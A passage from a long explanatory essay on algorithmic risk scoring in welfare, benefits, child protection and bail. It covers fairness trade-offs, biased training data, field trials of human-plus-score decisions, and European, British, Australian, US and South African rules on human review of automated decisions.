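An honest member of the first group is more than twice as likely to face a wrongful investigation. Nobody has made an arithmetical mistake or put prejudice into the model. Alexandra Chouldechova showed in 2017 that the gap follows from the base rates. If *b* is the base rate, *s* the share of true cases the system catches and *v* the share of its flags that are correct, then the share of honest people it flags is

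*f* = *b* / (1 − *b*) × (1 − *v*) / *v* × *s*

If *s* and *v* are the same for both groups but *b* differs, *f* must differ too, unless every flag is correct or the model catches nobody. Jon Kleinberg, Sendhil Mullainathan and Manish Raghavan proved a similar result for scores. Suppose a score of 0.3 means a 30 percent chance of dishonesty in every group, and likewise for other scores. Then the average score for honest people and the average score for dishonest people cannot both be the same across the two groups, unless the base rates are equal or the predictions are perfect.

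An agency can still equalise the measure it cares about most, but only by accepting a gap between the groups on another. To bring the first group's rate of wrong flags down to 5.6 percent while keeping half of all flags correct, it would have to catch only 22 percent of that group's misstatements, compared with 50 percent in the second. That may be acceptable if a flag stops someone's rent money. If a flag brings a visit from a nurse during a heatwave, the agency would be leaving more people in the first group without help, and it should probably equalise the share of true cases it finds instead. The agency cannot make this choice through mathematics alone, and people reading a bias test cannot see the choice unless they are told which measure the test uses.

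The conflict does not explain why Smart Check failed, however. The city had picked one measure, and the model missed it.

### What past investigations leave out

Agencies usually learn whether a claim was wrong only if somebody investigated it. Smart Check was built using 3,400 cases involving people whom officials had already found suspicious, but the model had to score everyone who applied.

This can mislead even a well-built model. Imagine 1,000 applicants who have two addresses on file. Caseworkers read their bank statements, investigate the 50 that look odd, and find errors in 30. Ten of the 950 applicants they don't investigate have also made errors. The true error rate is 4 percent, but a model trained only on the investigations, without the bank statements, will estimate it at 60 percent and flag far too many people with two addresses. Something like this might explain why Smart Check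 looked good on past cases and then flagged too many live applicants, but that is a guess.

The records also contain investigators' conclusions, which may be wrong. Sennay Ghebreab of the University of Amsterdam, whom the city consulted, warned that such data contain historic biases. If caseworkers had often wrongly found fault with one ethnic group, a model trained on their conclusions could flag members of that group more often. A bias test that checks the model against the same conclusions would miss the problem.

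A model trained on past investigations can also keep sending investigators back to the same people, as the Dutch tax administration's monitoring list did. If an agency checks one group four times as often as another and divides next year's checks in proportion to the mistakes it finds, the imbalance will continue every year, even if both groups make mistakes equally often. If it instead sends every investigator to the group with more recorded mistakes, the other group stops appearing in its data. The agency could see that the groups are alike by comparing the share of checks that find a mistake in each, but not if it never checked the second group.

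The standard remedy is to check some people at random, including those with low scores. But if 3 percent of claims are wrong, 1,000 random checks would find about 30 errors and put about 970 people with correct claims through a check, and the agency would still know the overall error rate only to within about one percentage point.

### The British benefits test

In November 2026, according to IBTimes UK, Britain's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) was testing a model that helps choose Universal Credit claims for "Targeted Case Reviews". Universal Credit is the main benefit for working-age people on low incomes. Staff use the reviews to check for underpayments as well as overpayments and fraud, according to Welfare Benefits Unit's *Targeted Case Review*. The campaign group Big Brother Watch says in *Secretive DWP Welfare Algorithms Put Millions’ Rights at Risk* that the department will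 review more than two million people by the end of the decade.

The department says that staff make all the decisions and that AI does not refer claims directly for fraud investigation. It made the second claim in reply to a member of parliament who had asked how many claims AI referred, how many referrals proved correct and how the rates differed between groups. Its answer, which UK Parliament published, included none of these figures.

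The department's record with an earlier model gives a better idea of what to expect. That model scores new claimants' requests for an advance while they wait for their first payment. An internal analysis in February 2024 found statistically significant disparities by age, disability, marital status and nationality, but the department saw "no immediate concerns of unfair treatment", according to Computer Weekly's *DWP ‘fairness analysis’ reveals bias in AI fraud detection system*. Parliament's Public Accounts Committee then concluded that the department had not done enough to understand the effects of machine learning, and the department promised to publish its analyses, according to Public Law Project's *DWP needs to assess bias in its automated systems, says committee*.

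DWP's *Universal Credit Advances Model* (2025), which appeared first, describes two good safeguards. Officials who review a request do not see its score or know that the model sent it, so they cannot simply defer to the model. They also receive a random sample of low-risk requests, which partly solves the problem of missing outcomes. Foxglove, a group that campaigns against harmful uses of technology, describes similar arrangements in *We forced the DWP to explain its benefits fraud algorithm* and concludes that the score does not influence the caseworker's review.

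The statistics are less reassuring. For each group, the department compared how often the model referred people and how often an official then refused the advance, which it counts as a correct referral:

| Group, and the group it is compared with | Relative chance of referral | Relative chance that a referral is correct |
|---|---|---|
| Non-UK nationals, with UK nationals | 2.27 | 0.97 |
| Ages 55 to 65, with ages 35 to 44 | 2.80 | 0.58 |
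| Couples, with single claimants | 0.83 | 0.24 |
| People reporting an illness, with others | 0.37 | 0.55 |

The model clearly performs badly for older claimants, since it refers them almost three times as often and is right much less often when it does. The department acknowledged this and said it would retrain the model. The result for couples is also a problem. If 40 percent of referrals of single claimants were correct, only about 10 percent of referrals of couples would be, yet the model refers couples nearly as often as single claimants. The department considered this a good result because both figures for couples are below 1, but that check ignores how far below 1 each figure is.

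The nationality figures resemble the example of the two groups. Referrals are about equally accurate for both, yet a legitimate request from a non-UK national is more than twice as likely to be referred to an official. Britain's watchdog for EU citizens' rights, IMA (2026), received assurances that nationality is not a risk factor in the model. That can be true despite the gap, because other facts may be linked to nationality, as they apparently were in Amsterdam. The department called the pattern inconsistent and promised to retrain the model for this too, but a model that works equally well for both groups will produce equally accurate but unequal referrals when base rates differ.

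A wrong referral for an advance usually does little harm, since the typical delay was one day when officials approved a high-risk request. The direct benefit is also modest. The model saved less than £5 million over three years by identifying about 7,000 requests that officials rejected, according to a letter quoted in Civil Service World's *What is the cost of DWP’s UC anti-fraud algorithm?*. That is roughly £700 per rejected request.

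A Targeted Case Review can be much harder on people, so the same disparities would matter more there. For *Fraud and Fair Process in Benefits Administration* (2026), Bennett, Meers and Tomlinson interviewed 22 claimants who had been through one, and their findings raise doubts about whether the process can stay fair as it grows. Disability News Service's *DWP destroyed my life, says disabled woman repeatedly forced through universal credit* (2026) describes an extreme case. Jane, a 64-year-old woman with a history of suicidal thoughts, attempted suicide because of the distress caused by a review that began in August 2024. The department started another less than three months after that one ended, and yet another in November 2026. It has apologised and told her it will not review her again.

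It is unclear whether software played any part in choosing Jane for review. But the first review ended with a demand for nearly £2,000, and a complaints body found that the department had given her wrong advice about her service charges. A model trained on past reviews could count her case as a success and select more people like her. Even if the model were equally accurate for every group, it would not account for the harm a review might do to her unless somebody supplied that information and designed the model to weigh it.

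### The case against predicting individuals

In *Against Predictive Optimization*, Wang, Kapoor, Barocas and Narayanan object to the whole practice of basing decisions on predictions about individuals, and they list seven recurring flaws. An accurate prediction may not lead to a good decision. Developers often predict what they can measure, such as arrests, instead of what matters, such as crimes. The people a system is used on differ from those in its training data, and their futures are hard to predict in any case. Technical repairs do not remove disparities between groups. Giving people a real chance to contest decisions uses up the savings that justified the system. People also change their behaviour once they know what the system rewards.

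The claim about unpredictable futures has strong support. In a study published in 2020, 160 research teams used thousands of facts about American children and their families to predict six outcomes, such as school grades and eviction. The best models were not very accurate, and were only slightly better than a simple formula that used four facts. More data or a more powerful model may not help much when the outcome depends on events that have not happened yet.

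This objection applies less to Smart Check than de Zwart suggested when he said that the city was judging citizens' future behaviour. Any errors in an application are already there when someone submits it, and an investigator can find them. Ana can disprove a suspicion about her October wages with a payslip, but a defendant in jail cannot prove that he would have turned up for his trial. Some of the other flaws do apply to Smart Check. Its training data came from people whom officials already suspected, and after its developers removed one bias, another appeared.

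The best reply is that officials cannot avoid predicting. They do not have time to investigate everyone, and a caseworker who picks out a suspicious application is also predicting, usually without anyone measuring how often she is wrong. Until 2007 Amsterdam visited the home of every welfare applicant, which was even-handed but intrusive. A lottery would give every applicant the same chance of being investigated, but more of the investigations would find nothing. A model does not need to be very accurate to improve on these options.

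The reply succeeds only if the model does better than the alternative, which Wang and colleagues want developers to prove before they use it. Amsterdam tried to prove this and could not. Besides choosing between a model, a caseworker and a lottery, an agency can change what happens after the prediction. De Zwart asked why the city did not build an algorithm to find people who are entitled to welfare but have not applied. Such a model would probably have many of the same flaws, but most of the people it wrongly flagged would only receive a letter they did not need.

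## Whether people decide better without the system

Amsterdam tested its model against its own caseworkers and found no improvement. In their fourth claim, critics go further and argue that automated analysis leaves people worse off than human judgement would have. To test this in a particular agency, a researcher needs to compare how well officials decide with and without the system. People often confuse this with how well the system would do by itself. A few trials in working agencies, most of them in child protection, have compared officials with and without the system, and some of the results favour the systems.

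### The case for algorithms

Defenders of algorithms start with the weaknesses of human judgement. In *Noise* (2021), Daniel Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein collect evidence that professionals judging similar cases reach very different answers. Among American asylum judges who received their cases at random, one admitted 5 percent of applicants and another 88 percent. Executives at an insurance company expected two of their underwriters to differ by about 10 percent when pricing the same risk, but the typical difference was 55 percent.

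Kahneman and colleagues call this scatter noise. Bias, by contrast, is an average error in one direction. If noise is measured as a standard deviation, the two combine in a standard formula:

mean squared error = bias² + noise²

Suppose a man needs 40 hours of home care a week, and five nurses who assess him separately would award 30, 35, 40, 45 and 50 hours. Their bias is zero because they are right on average, but their squared noise is 50. A formula that always awards him 44 hours has a squared bias of 16 and no noise. By this measure the formula is much better. It is never right about him, but only one of the nurses would have come closer.

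An agency can also reduce noise without software. The average of awards made independently by four nurses would have a squared noise of 12.5, which beats the formula. Kahneman and colleagues recommend averaging independent judgements, but four home visits cost four times as much as one.

Human decisions can be prejudiced as well as noisy. *Discrimination in Multi-Phase Systems* (Baron, Doyle and colleagues, 2024) found that calls about Black children were 55 percent more likely to end in foster care than calls about white children with the same potential for future maltreatment at home. Hotline screeners accounted for up to 19 percent of this gap, and investigators for the rest. The gap was concentrated among children who were at risk, so officials may have been failing white children by leaving them in dangerous homes. Such prejudice is harder to audit than bias in a model, because nobody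 can make an investigator decide the same case again with only the child's race changed.

The best-known comparison between officials and an algorithm concerns bail in New York City. In *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (2018), Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues estimated that a model could have cut misconduct by released defendants by up to 24.7 percent without jailing more people, or jailed up to 41.9 percent fewer people without increasing misconduct. They measured misconduct mainly by missed hearings. They also estimated that the model could have done this while reducing racial disparities.

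These figures assume that the model decides alone. A judge who sees a score but can ignore it may do much worse than the model alone, as Kentucky's experience suggests. Ludwig, Mullainathan and Rambachan (2024), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Algorithms*, estimate that algorithms in regulation, criminal justice, medicine and education could each save governments more than they cost. They argue that this justifies more development and careful testing, not immediate use everywhere.

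### A trial in Colorado

The most informative field trial took place in one of Colorado's largest counties between November 2020 and March 2022. When someone reports possible abuse or neglect there, a hotline worker writes down the allegation. The next weekday morning, a team of about five social workers reads it out, looks up the family's records and decides whether to send an investigator. They send one for about 30 percent of reports.

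In *Better Together?*, Grimon and Mills (2026) tested what happened when these teams could also see a risk score from 1 to 20. The score estimated how likely the agency was to place a child in foster care within two years. The chance was under 0.5 percent for a score of 1, 14 percent for a score of 15 and 48 percent for a score of 20. The model relied mostly on the family's past contact with the agency and did not use the new allegation.

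The trial covered 4,681 children named in 2,832 reports. It randomly assigned each household to have its scores either shown to teams or not, and the household kept its assignment if someone reported it again. Teams did not have to use the tool, but their notes show they looked at the score in at least 73 percent of cases where it was available.

An agency's own records are a poor measure of whether children are safer, because its decisions affect what goes into them. Grimon and Mills therefore used hospital records from the whole state, starting 30 days after each child entered the trial. They built an index of harm from six kinds of visit that can indicate maltreatment, including injuries, self-harm and exposure to drugs. The index was 0.05 standard deviations lower where teams could see the score. A difference this large would arise by chance about 5 percent of the time if the tool had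 no effect.

Injury admissions fell by 21 percent, from 0.166 to about 0.132 per child, but the data are compatible with anything from a fall of about 43 percent to a rise of about 2 percent. The share of children with the most extreme harm scores fell by a larger proportion, from 1.5 to 0.6 percent, but the researchers had not planned that comparison. All six components of the index moved in the same direction, which makes a real benefit more plausible.

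Rhema Vaithianathan's research centre built the tool and supplied the trial's scores and random assignments, and she co-leads the research programme that includes the trial. The hospital records, however, came from outside the agency and the centre.

### How the score helped staff who did not follow it

Staff with the score chose different children to investigate, though they investigated no more families than before and did not investigate high-scoring children more often. The children they did not investigate had fewer worrying hospital visits afterwards than those whom teams without the score did not investigate. Investigators also found injuries on 11 percent of the children they visited, up from 6 percent.

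With the score available, teams more often mentioned siblings, custody and what had changed since earlier reports in their notes, which may help explain how this happened. Grimon and Mills suggest that because the score summarised the family's history, teams could focus more on the new allegation. The benefits were concentrated in complicated cases, such as those where the notes showed uncertainty. The trial cannot rule out that seeing any number at all would have prompted teams to look more closely at the family's history.

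A team can have good reasons not to act on a high score. The agency had investigated 30 percent of the highest-scoring children in the previous year, so another visit might have achieved little. State law also forbids an investigation when the allegation would not amount to abuse or neglect, and requires one for some allegations whatever the score.

The findings on race are promising but uncertain. Without the tool, Black children in the lower-scoring half of the sample were 60 percentage points more likely to be investigated than other children with similar scores, whereas the rates were about the same when the tool was used. But the trial included only 170 Black children, and some of the groups compared may have had as few as 23, so one child could change a group's rate by more than four points. Across all scores, the share of Black children investigated was 13 points lower with the tool,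 but this estimate is too imprecise to rule out chance.

The gaps in hospital harm also narrowed by 50 to 80 percent for Black, Hispanic, female and low-income children compared with others, but none of these reductions was statistically significant. Earlier versions of the study reported them as highly significant when tested together, but Grimon and Mills later traced that result to an error in their use of statistical software. The trial therefore gives some reassurance that the tool did not worsen inequality, but it does not show that the tool reduced it.

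### Whether the tool would have done better alone

The law does not allow the tool to decide by itself, so the trial could not test this. Grimon and Mills instead estimated what would have happened if the agency had investigated the 30 percent of children with the highest scores. Where the tool would have made the same choice as staff, they already knew the outcome. Where staff had investigated a child whom the tool would not have selected, the researchers assumed that the child would have been no worse off without a visit, which favours the tool. For children whom only the tool would have selected, they tried a range of possible benefits from a visit.

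Staff using the tool still did better than the tool alone under realistic assumptions, but the difference was small enough to be due to chance. The estimate is therefore stronger evidence that staff did no worse than the tool than that they did better. Relying on the tool alone would also have sent investigators to Hispanic and low-income children significantly more often than staff did without it.

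Grimon and Mills also considered a rule that would require staff to investigate the highest-scoring children. Among children with a score of 20 whom staff did not investigate, the later harm index was almost 0.6 standard deviations above average without the tool and about 0.1 above with it. Staff who could see the scores were already investigating most of the children the rule would have protected.

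The critics' fourth claim was probably false in this county. On the best available estimate, more children would have been hurt if staff had made decisions without the tool. But the result also does not support replacing an agency's staff with the tool.

### Northampton County, where high scores changed decisions

*Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector* (Baron, Ghosh and Lombardo, 2026) reports a trial with 4,752 child referrals over 14 months in Northampton County, Pennsylvania. Supervisors there decide which cases need closer scrutiny, and the trial gave them a risk score alongside the usual records. The score increased foster placements and services for the children at highest predicted risk and changed little for the others. It also reduced later reports of maltreatment. The researchers found no evidence that it widened racial disparities.

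High scores did not make an investigation more likely in the Colorado trial, but they led to more intervention in the Northampton trial. The most likely reason is that staff were making different decisions. The Colorado teams were choosing whether to open an investigation based on a phone call. In Northampton, Baron told StateScoop's *Why don’t more child welfare agencies use predictive risk models?*, the score encouraged supervisors and workers to pay particular attention to a family but was not an instruction to remove the child. A supervisor who looks more closely at an open case can arrange services or propose a placement.

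The trials also measure success differently. A fall in later reports may mean that children are safer, but a child who has moved to a foster home also has fewer chances to be reported as a victim of her parents. This could explain some of the fall in Northampton. In Colorado the score had no detectable effect on later reports, even though injuries seem to have fallen. Grimon and Mills think report counts are a noisy measure of children's welfare. Hospital records from Northampton would help show whether children there became safer.

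The score can also affect the outcome it predicts, because staff who see a high score may then place the child in foster care. Suppose 100 children each have a 38 percent chance of placement when nobody sees their scores. Their supervisors see the scores, become worried and place 45 of them. The model now appears to have underestimated the danger, and if the agency retrains it on these cases, it will give similar children even higher scores. The agency could avoid this by continuing to hide the scores in a random sample of cases and checking the model against those.

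### Trials in which little changed

Results in Douglas County, another part of Colorado, were less encouraging. Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues (2026), in *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?*, studied transcripts of team meetings about 207 reports. In some of these meetings, staff had access to a similar score. They paid attention to very high and very low scores but ignored those in the middle. When a score conflicted with their own view, they said the model gave too much weight to the past and did not account for the context. The researchers found only two decisions that staff changed because of a high score.

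This does not necessarily conflict with the larger Colorado trial, where the benefit also came without staff following high scores. A score could change a team's decision by prompting it to ask who has custody, even if no one mentions the score as a reason. But the transcripts do not show that scores helped in this way in Douglas County.

The wider trial there could not settle the question. According to Grimon and Mills, it found slightly shorter discussions and some change in investigation rates, but it was too small to detect effects on children, and the pandemic disrupted it. It also assigned the tool to teams on particular days rather than to families, so a family reported again could move from one group to the other. Over time, this leaves hardly any untouched group for comparison. If half of all meetings have the score, a child reported three times has only a one-in-eight chance of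 never being discussed with it.

A technical fault created a much larger natural experiment in a county in the western United States, where the score appeared in morning meetings but not afternoon ones. Haim and Vaithianathan (2026), in *Predictive Algorithms in the Frontlines of the Administrative State*, used about 130,000 records to compare how morning and afternoon decisions changed after the tool arrived. With the score, staff investigated fewer low-risk reports and sent more of the remaining families down a less intrusive track, but they did not treat high-risk reports differently. The effects were small and faded over time, which is a reason to be cautious about any trial that ends after a year or so.

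In criminal justice, the best comparable trial found no improvement in a judge's decisions. *Does AI Help Humans Make Better Decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner, Imai and colleagues, 2024) analysed nearly 1,900 cases from Dane County, Wisconsin, in which the judge decided whether to require cash bail. A random half of the case files included a risk assessment based on the defendant's age and criminal record, with a recommendation. Both halves should have contained about the same share of people who would misbehave if released without cash bail, so the researchers could test whether the assessment helped the judge identify them.

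In the Dane County trial, the judge decided no better alone than with the algorithm's advice, but better than the algorithm would have on its own. Following its recommendations automatically would have required cash bail unnecessarily more often for non-white defendants than for white ones. The critics' fourth claim therefore holds in Dane County only if the algorithm replaces the judge. The trial covered a single judge and a simple points-based tool, so it cannot overturn the New York estimates, but it is a reason not to assume that what works in a simulation will also work in court.

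Results also vary widely in laboratory studies. In a 2024 review of 106 experiments, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone found that people and AI together usually did better than people alone, but on average did worse than the better of the two alone. When people were better than the AI, the combination tended to beat both. This fits the Colorado trial, since the staff knew what the caller had said, which the model's data did not include.

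### Recruiters at a Danish job portal

Some evidence from outside government suggests that people and software can be fairer together. Recruiters at Jobindex, Denmark's largest job portal, search a database of more than 180,000 CVs and contact people who might suit a vacancy. Since 2023, software has first shown them a list of recommended candidates, which they can use or skip. In *Human, Algorithm, or Both?*, Kaya and Bogers (2026) analysed 58,765 vacancies from April 2023 to July 2025, for which recruiters contacted candidates about 1.35 million times.

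They measured fairness as the rate at which qualified women were selected divided by the rate for qualified men. If recruiters contacted 10 percent of qualified women and 12 percent of qualified men, the ratio would be 0.83, where 1 means equal rates. By this measure, the recommendations alone were the least fair. Recruiters searching by themselves did better, and recruiters who looked at the recommendations before searching themselves did best. More deliberation was also associated with fairer results.

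However, recruiters chose when to use the recommendations, often based on the industry and how hard the vacancy seemed to fill. The vacancies where they used them might have produced more equal lists anyway, so the study is much weaker evidence than a randomised trial would be that the combination caused the improvement. Kaya also works for Jobindex, and the company does not know who eventually got the jobs.

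The interface may also explain why human involvement helped here but not in the European Commission's hiring experiment. Jobindex hides candidates' names, photos and gender from its recruiters, so recruiters broadening a list that leaned towards one gender could not act on those details. Participants in the Commission's experiment saw each applicant's gender and nationality.

### What the successful cases had in common

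The Colorado teams had at least four advantages. They knew the current allegation, which the model did not use. They discussed each case until they all agreed. They had full authority to depart from the score, and managers set no target for agreeing with it. They heard the allegation before anyone opened the tool, so the score was not the first thing they learned about the child. These conditions would pass all four tests for displacement. The other encouraging cases shared some of these conditions, since supervisors in Northampton kept their discretion and the Danish recruiters could ignore the recommended list.

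No trial has varied these conditions one at a time, so nobody knows which of them matter. In Colorado, larger teams seem to have reduced some disparities more, but people were not randomly assigned to teams. The conditions also don't guarantee success. Staff in Douglas County also worked in teams, had information the model lacked and were free to disagree with it. Most of the bail judges in Angelova's study had extra information and full authority, but used them to make worse decisions than the algorithm. Unlike a judge deciding alone, members of the Colorado teams could correct one another.

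A tool introduced to save staff time clearly differs from the one that worked in Colorado. Before its randomised trial, Northampton County tried a version that reduced human checking. Supervisors normally approved every decision not to investigate a report, but *New AI tool helps Northampton Co*, a local news report, describes a trial run in which they did not have to read the file if the score was between 1 and 8. The model used the family's history, so a first report about a child could easily receive a low score. If the first screener had misjudged a serious allegation in such a report, nobody would take a second look. The county also tried using a score as a reason to look more closely at a family.

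The US government's case for these tools includes both purposes. The Administration for Children and Families (ACF), the federal child welfare agency, argues in *Modernizing Child Welfare Technologies and Tools* (2026) that they are more accurate and consistent than manual checklists and "far less resource-intensive". In August 2026 it gave $6 million to ten jurisdictions to try them, according to OFA Peer TA's *ACF Awards $6 Million to 10 Jurisdictions* (2026). Replacing a long checklist with an automatic score could free social workers to spend more time on each family. But an agency that used the time saved to employ fewer social workers could not expect the Colorado results, because teams there spent as long on each case as they had without the score.

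The Colorado tool may have saved money in another way. It cost about $280,000 over two years, and Grimon and Mills estimate that it kept about 20 children out of the group with the most extreme harm. At a public cost of at least $62,500 for each maltreated child, that would save $1.25 million. The figure is rough, because many of these children may already have been maltreated, but it shows that a tool can pay for itself by preventing harm, without the agency cutting staff. The contractors in the WISeR trial, by contrast, earn more when they deny care.

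### When the child and the parent are both vulnerable

A child who cannot report abuse is vulnerable, and so is a poor parent who may lose that child because of a mistake. In a benefit office, a wrongful suspension harms Ana, while failing to suspend a payment costs the government money. In child protection, both kinds of error can ruin someone's life. A false positive can also harm the child by needlessly separating her from her family.

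The Colorado trial avoided part of this conflict because the number of investigations stayed the same. If a team that investigates 30 families out of 100 uses the score to replace five of its choices, it still visits 30 families. The change is worthwhile if the newly chosen children are in more danger than those they replace. The conflict is harder to avoid in Northampton, where the score led to more foster placements. Those placements were justified only if enough of the children were safer away from home to outweigh the harm to those who were not.

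An agency cannot settle this by weighing the two errors and setting a score threshold to match, because the score does not measure danger at home. A Colorado score of 20 means a 48 percent chance that the agency will place the child in foster care, so it predicts what officials will do as well as what parents will do. If officials have removed children too readily from poor families, poor families who pose little danger will get high scores.

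Public records can also make poor parents look more dangerous than others. If one mother is treated for alcohol dependence at a public clinic and another at a private one, a model that uses public health records includes only the first mother's treatment, so it gives her child a higher score. She is then more likely to be investigated, while the second mother's child is more likely to be overlooked. According to StateScoop, more than 75 percent of American children taken into foster care are removed because of alleged neglect, and a United Nations report found that such allegations often stem from conditions of poverty, such as unstable housing or a lack of food.

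Equal treatment does not resolve the conflict either. If an agency investigates 60 percent of reports about Black children and 40 percent of those about white children, it can narrow the gap to five points by raising the rate for white children to 55 percent or by cutting the rate for Black children to 45 percent. NCCPR (2019), an American group that campaigns against needless removals, accused Allegheny County of narrowing its gap by investigating more white families, when it should have treated Black families more like white ones. An earlier version of Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan (2026), *Algorithms, Humans, and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems*, found that the county's tool had reduced racial gaps in investigations and removals, but a smaller gap alone does not answer NCCPR's objection. The Colorado result for low-scoring Black children does answer it,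 if the result is real, because the teams investigated fewer of them.

The parent's claim is strongest when she has no way to correct a mistake. AP reported that families in Allegheny County and their lawyers could not learn the families' scores, so a mother could not point out that her score was based on a false record. Her claim is weaker when a high score leads only to an offer she can refuse, such as childcare or help with the rent.

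To know whether it has struck the right balance, an agency has to look for the harm investigations cause as well as the harm they could have prevented. The Colorado trial counted children's injuries with unusual care, but hospital records cannot show whether an investigation led to a parent losing her job or left a child afraid of being taken away.

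## The right to human review, and oversight of the institution

A mother in Allegheny County who wanted to challenge her family's score could not find out what it was. European law might have given her a right to an explanation, and perhaps a right to have a person reconsider the decision. Most lawmakers who worry about automated decisions have relied on case-by-case review, in which a human checks individual outputs. The main alternative is institutional oversight, which controls whether and how an organisation may use a system, based on evidence about the system's overall results.

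### What European data protection law guarantees

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation gives people the right not to be subject to a decision that software makes alone, if it has legal effects or affects them in a similarly serious way. An organisation may still automate such a decision if this is necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it, or if the person explicitly consents. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person has the right to have a human look at the case, to give her side and to contest the outcome. A benefit agency would normally rely on a law that authorises automation, and that law must contain suitable safeguards of its own.

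None of this helps Ana if her reviewer's click counts as a human decision. Green notes that European regulators have said a "token gesture" is not enough, but Ana would have to show that her reviewer made only a token gesture, in an office she has never seen.

In December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice closed off another way around Article 22 in the SCHUFA case (C-634/21). A bank had refused a German woman a loan after receiving her score from SCHUFA, a credit-reference company. SCHUFA would not give her the details of the calculation, and argued that the bank had made the decision. The bank could not have explained the score, because it did not know how SCHUFA had calculated it. The court held that producing a score is itself an automated decision if the lender draws strongly on it. A scoring company can therefore have duties under Article 22 even if it does not decide who gets a loan.

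The court did not say how much influence is enough. The answer was fairly clear in that case because, according to the German court that referred it, banks refused a loan almost every time the score was low. It would be much less clear for an agency whose staff depart from the score in one case in ten, and the agreement rate alone can't settle the question.

In February 2025 the same court ruled on what companies must explain (C-203/22). An Austrian mobile phone operator had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet. The court held that the customer was entitled to an understandable explanation of which personal data Dun & Bradstreet had used and how. Saying how different data would have changed the result might be enough, but handing over the formula would not. A company that claims its explanation would reveal a trade secret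 must show the information to a regulator or court, which then decides how much the customer may see.

This kind of explanation would help Ana. If the agency told her that her score would have been below 0.1 had her employer reported October's pay on time, she would know which payslip to send. She would still not know whether the agency flags home-care workers more often than office workers, because finding that out requires other people's data.

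In November 2025 the European Commission proposed rewriting Article 22 as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package meant to simplify EU digital law. EDRi (2026), a network of digital-rights groups, objects that the new version would turn a prohibition with limited exceptions into a permission with conditions. The new version would also let a company treat automation as necessary for a contract even if a person could make the same decision. AK Europa (2026), the Brussels office of Austria's Chamber of Labour, also reads the proposal as a move away from a general ban.

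National governments, which negotiate through the Council of the EU, have resisted part of this. According to EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026), the governments' first compromise text appeared to drop the change to the article's structure. A June draft, the Council of the EU's *Mandate for negotiations with the European Parliament* (2026), describes a right not to be subject to automated decisions but keeps the looser reading of "necessary". That reading would affect borrowers and insurance customers more than benefit claimants, because benefit agencies seldom rely on a contract.

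The governments agreed their position on 21 October (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026). Final talks cannot start until the European Parliament has agreed its own position (White, *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*). A draft from two parliamentary committees largely keeps the safeguards on automated decisions that an earlier civil liberties draft proposed (MLex, *Data intermediation, Data Act expanded in EU lawmakers' Digital Omnibus draft report*, 2026). For now, the existing Article 22 remains in force.

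### What the AI Act requires of a reviewer

The EU's AI Act deals more directly with the reviewer's job. It treats systems as high-risk if they help to decide, for example, who gets public benefits, credit, a job or asylum. Article 14 requires developers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. A reviewer must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse it, and stop the system. She must also be able to remain aware of automation bias, which the article names. Article 26 requires the organisation using the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

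Of the four conditions for a real decision, these articles cover authority and, in part, information. They do not limit the number of cases in a reviewer's queue or forbid managers to penalise overrides, though a lawyer could argue that nobody oversees a system effectively in 1.2 seconds per case. They also set no minimum share of wrong outputs that reviewers must catch. Awareness of automation bias is a poor substitute for such a minimum, since Green cites research in which the bias persisted despite training and explicit instructions to verify the system.

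The Act's definition of AI also excludes programs that only carry out rules written by people. Robodebt's averaging formula would therefore fall outside it, and Cigna's list of permitted pairs probably would too.

Organisations now have longer to comply. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), a law firm's summary of an amendment that took effect in July, explains that the duties for stand-alone high-risk systems will start on 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026. Systems already on the market by then will be exempt unless they are substantially modified afterwards, but those meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. A bank that buys a scoring model in November 2027 may therefore never have to meet Article 14 if the model isn't substantially modified, while a benefit agency with a model of the same age would have until 2030.

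### Britain, Australia and the United States

Britain has already loosened its version of Article 22. Under the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, organisations may let software make most of the decisions that significantly affect people, provided they inform those people, let them respond and contest the decision, and give them access to human intervention. A stricter rule remains for decisions based on sensitive data such as health or ethnicity. The Act defines a solely automated decision more clearly than the EU regulation does, as one with no "meaningful human involvement". Decisions by an official who approves recommendations without considering them should therefore count as solely automated, but a claimant still has to find out that the official works this way.

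Australia has no general right to human review of automated decisions. From 10 December 2026, its privacy law will require organisations to state in their privacy policies what kinds of significant decisions their software makes or substantially helps to make. A claimant will be able to learn that software may be involved, but the disclosure will not help her correct a mistake. The Royal Commission on Robodebt recommended a legal framework for automated decisions and a public body that could monitor and audit them.

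The United States has no general federal right to human review either, but several states have passed laws on insurance denials. California's Physicians Make Decisions Act, in force since January 2025, allows only a licensed physician or another qualified health professional to refuse care as medically unnecessary. Arizona requires a medical director to review such denials individually and use independent judgement. Texas bars the companies that review treatment requests from letting an automated system make an adverse decision, even in part.

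These laws may not change much, since many states already required a doctor's review when Cigna's doctors were reportedly signing denials in batches. Arizona's rule at least forbids that practice, but a regulator would need records of how long each review took to enforce it. State insurance laws also don't apply to employers who pay their workers' medical bills directly, which is how most Americans insured through work are covered. Federal law governs Medicare Advantage, so a state law like these would probably not have protected the patients in the nH Predict lawsuit.

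### The South African grant case

A South African court has ruled on the whole automated system used to assess applications for the Social Relief of Distress grant, which pays R370 (about $23) a month to people with almost no income. Regulations introduced in 2022 required people to apply online and relied on automated checks of their bank accounts and government records. The legal scholar Mark Gaffley explains in Wits University's *Governments shouldn’t rely on AI to decide who gets a social grant* (2026) that any bank deposit could count as income, including a loan or money the applicant was holding for someone else. If a woman's brother sent her R700 towards a funeral, for example, she would exceed the monthly income limit of R624.

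According to Gaffley, the number of recipients fell from 16 million at the start to 5.6 million by 2022. Wrongful refusals may not explain the whole drop, because the government changed other rules of the grant at the same time.

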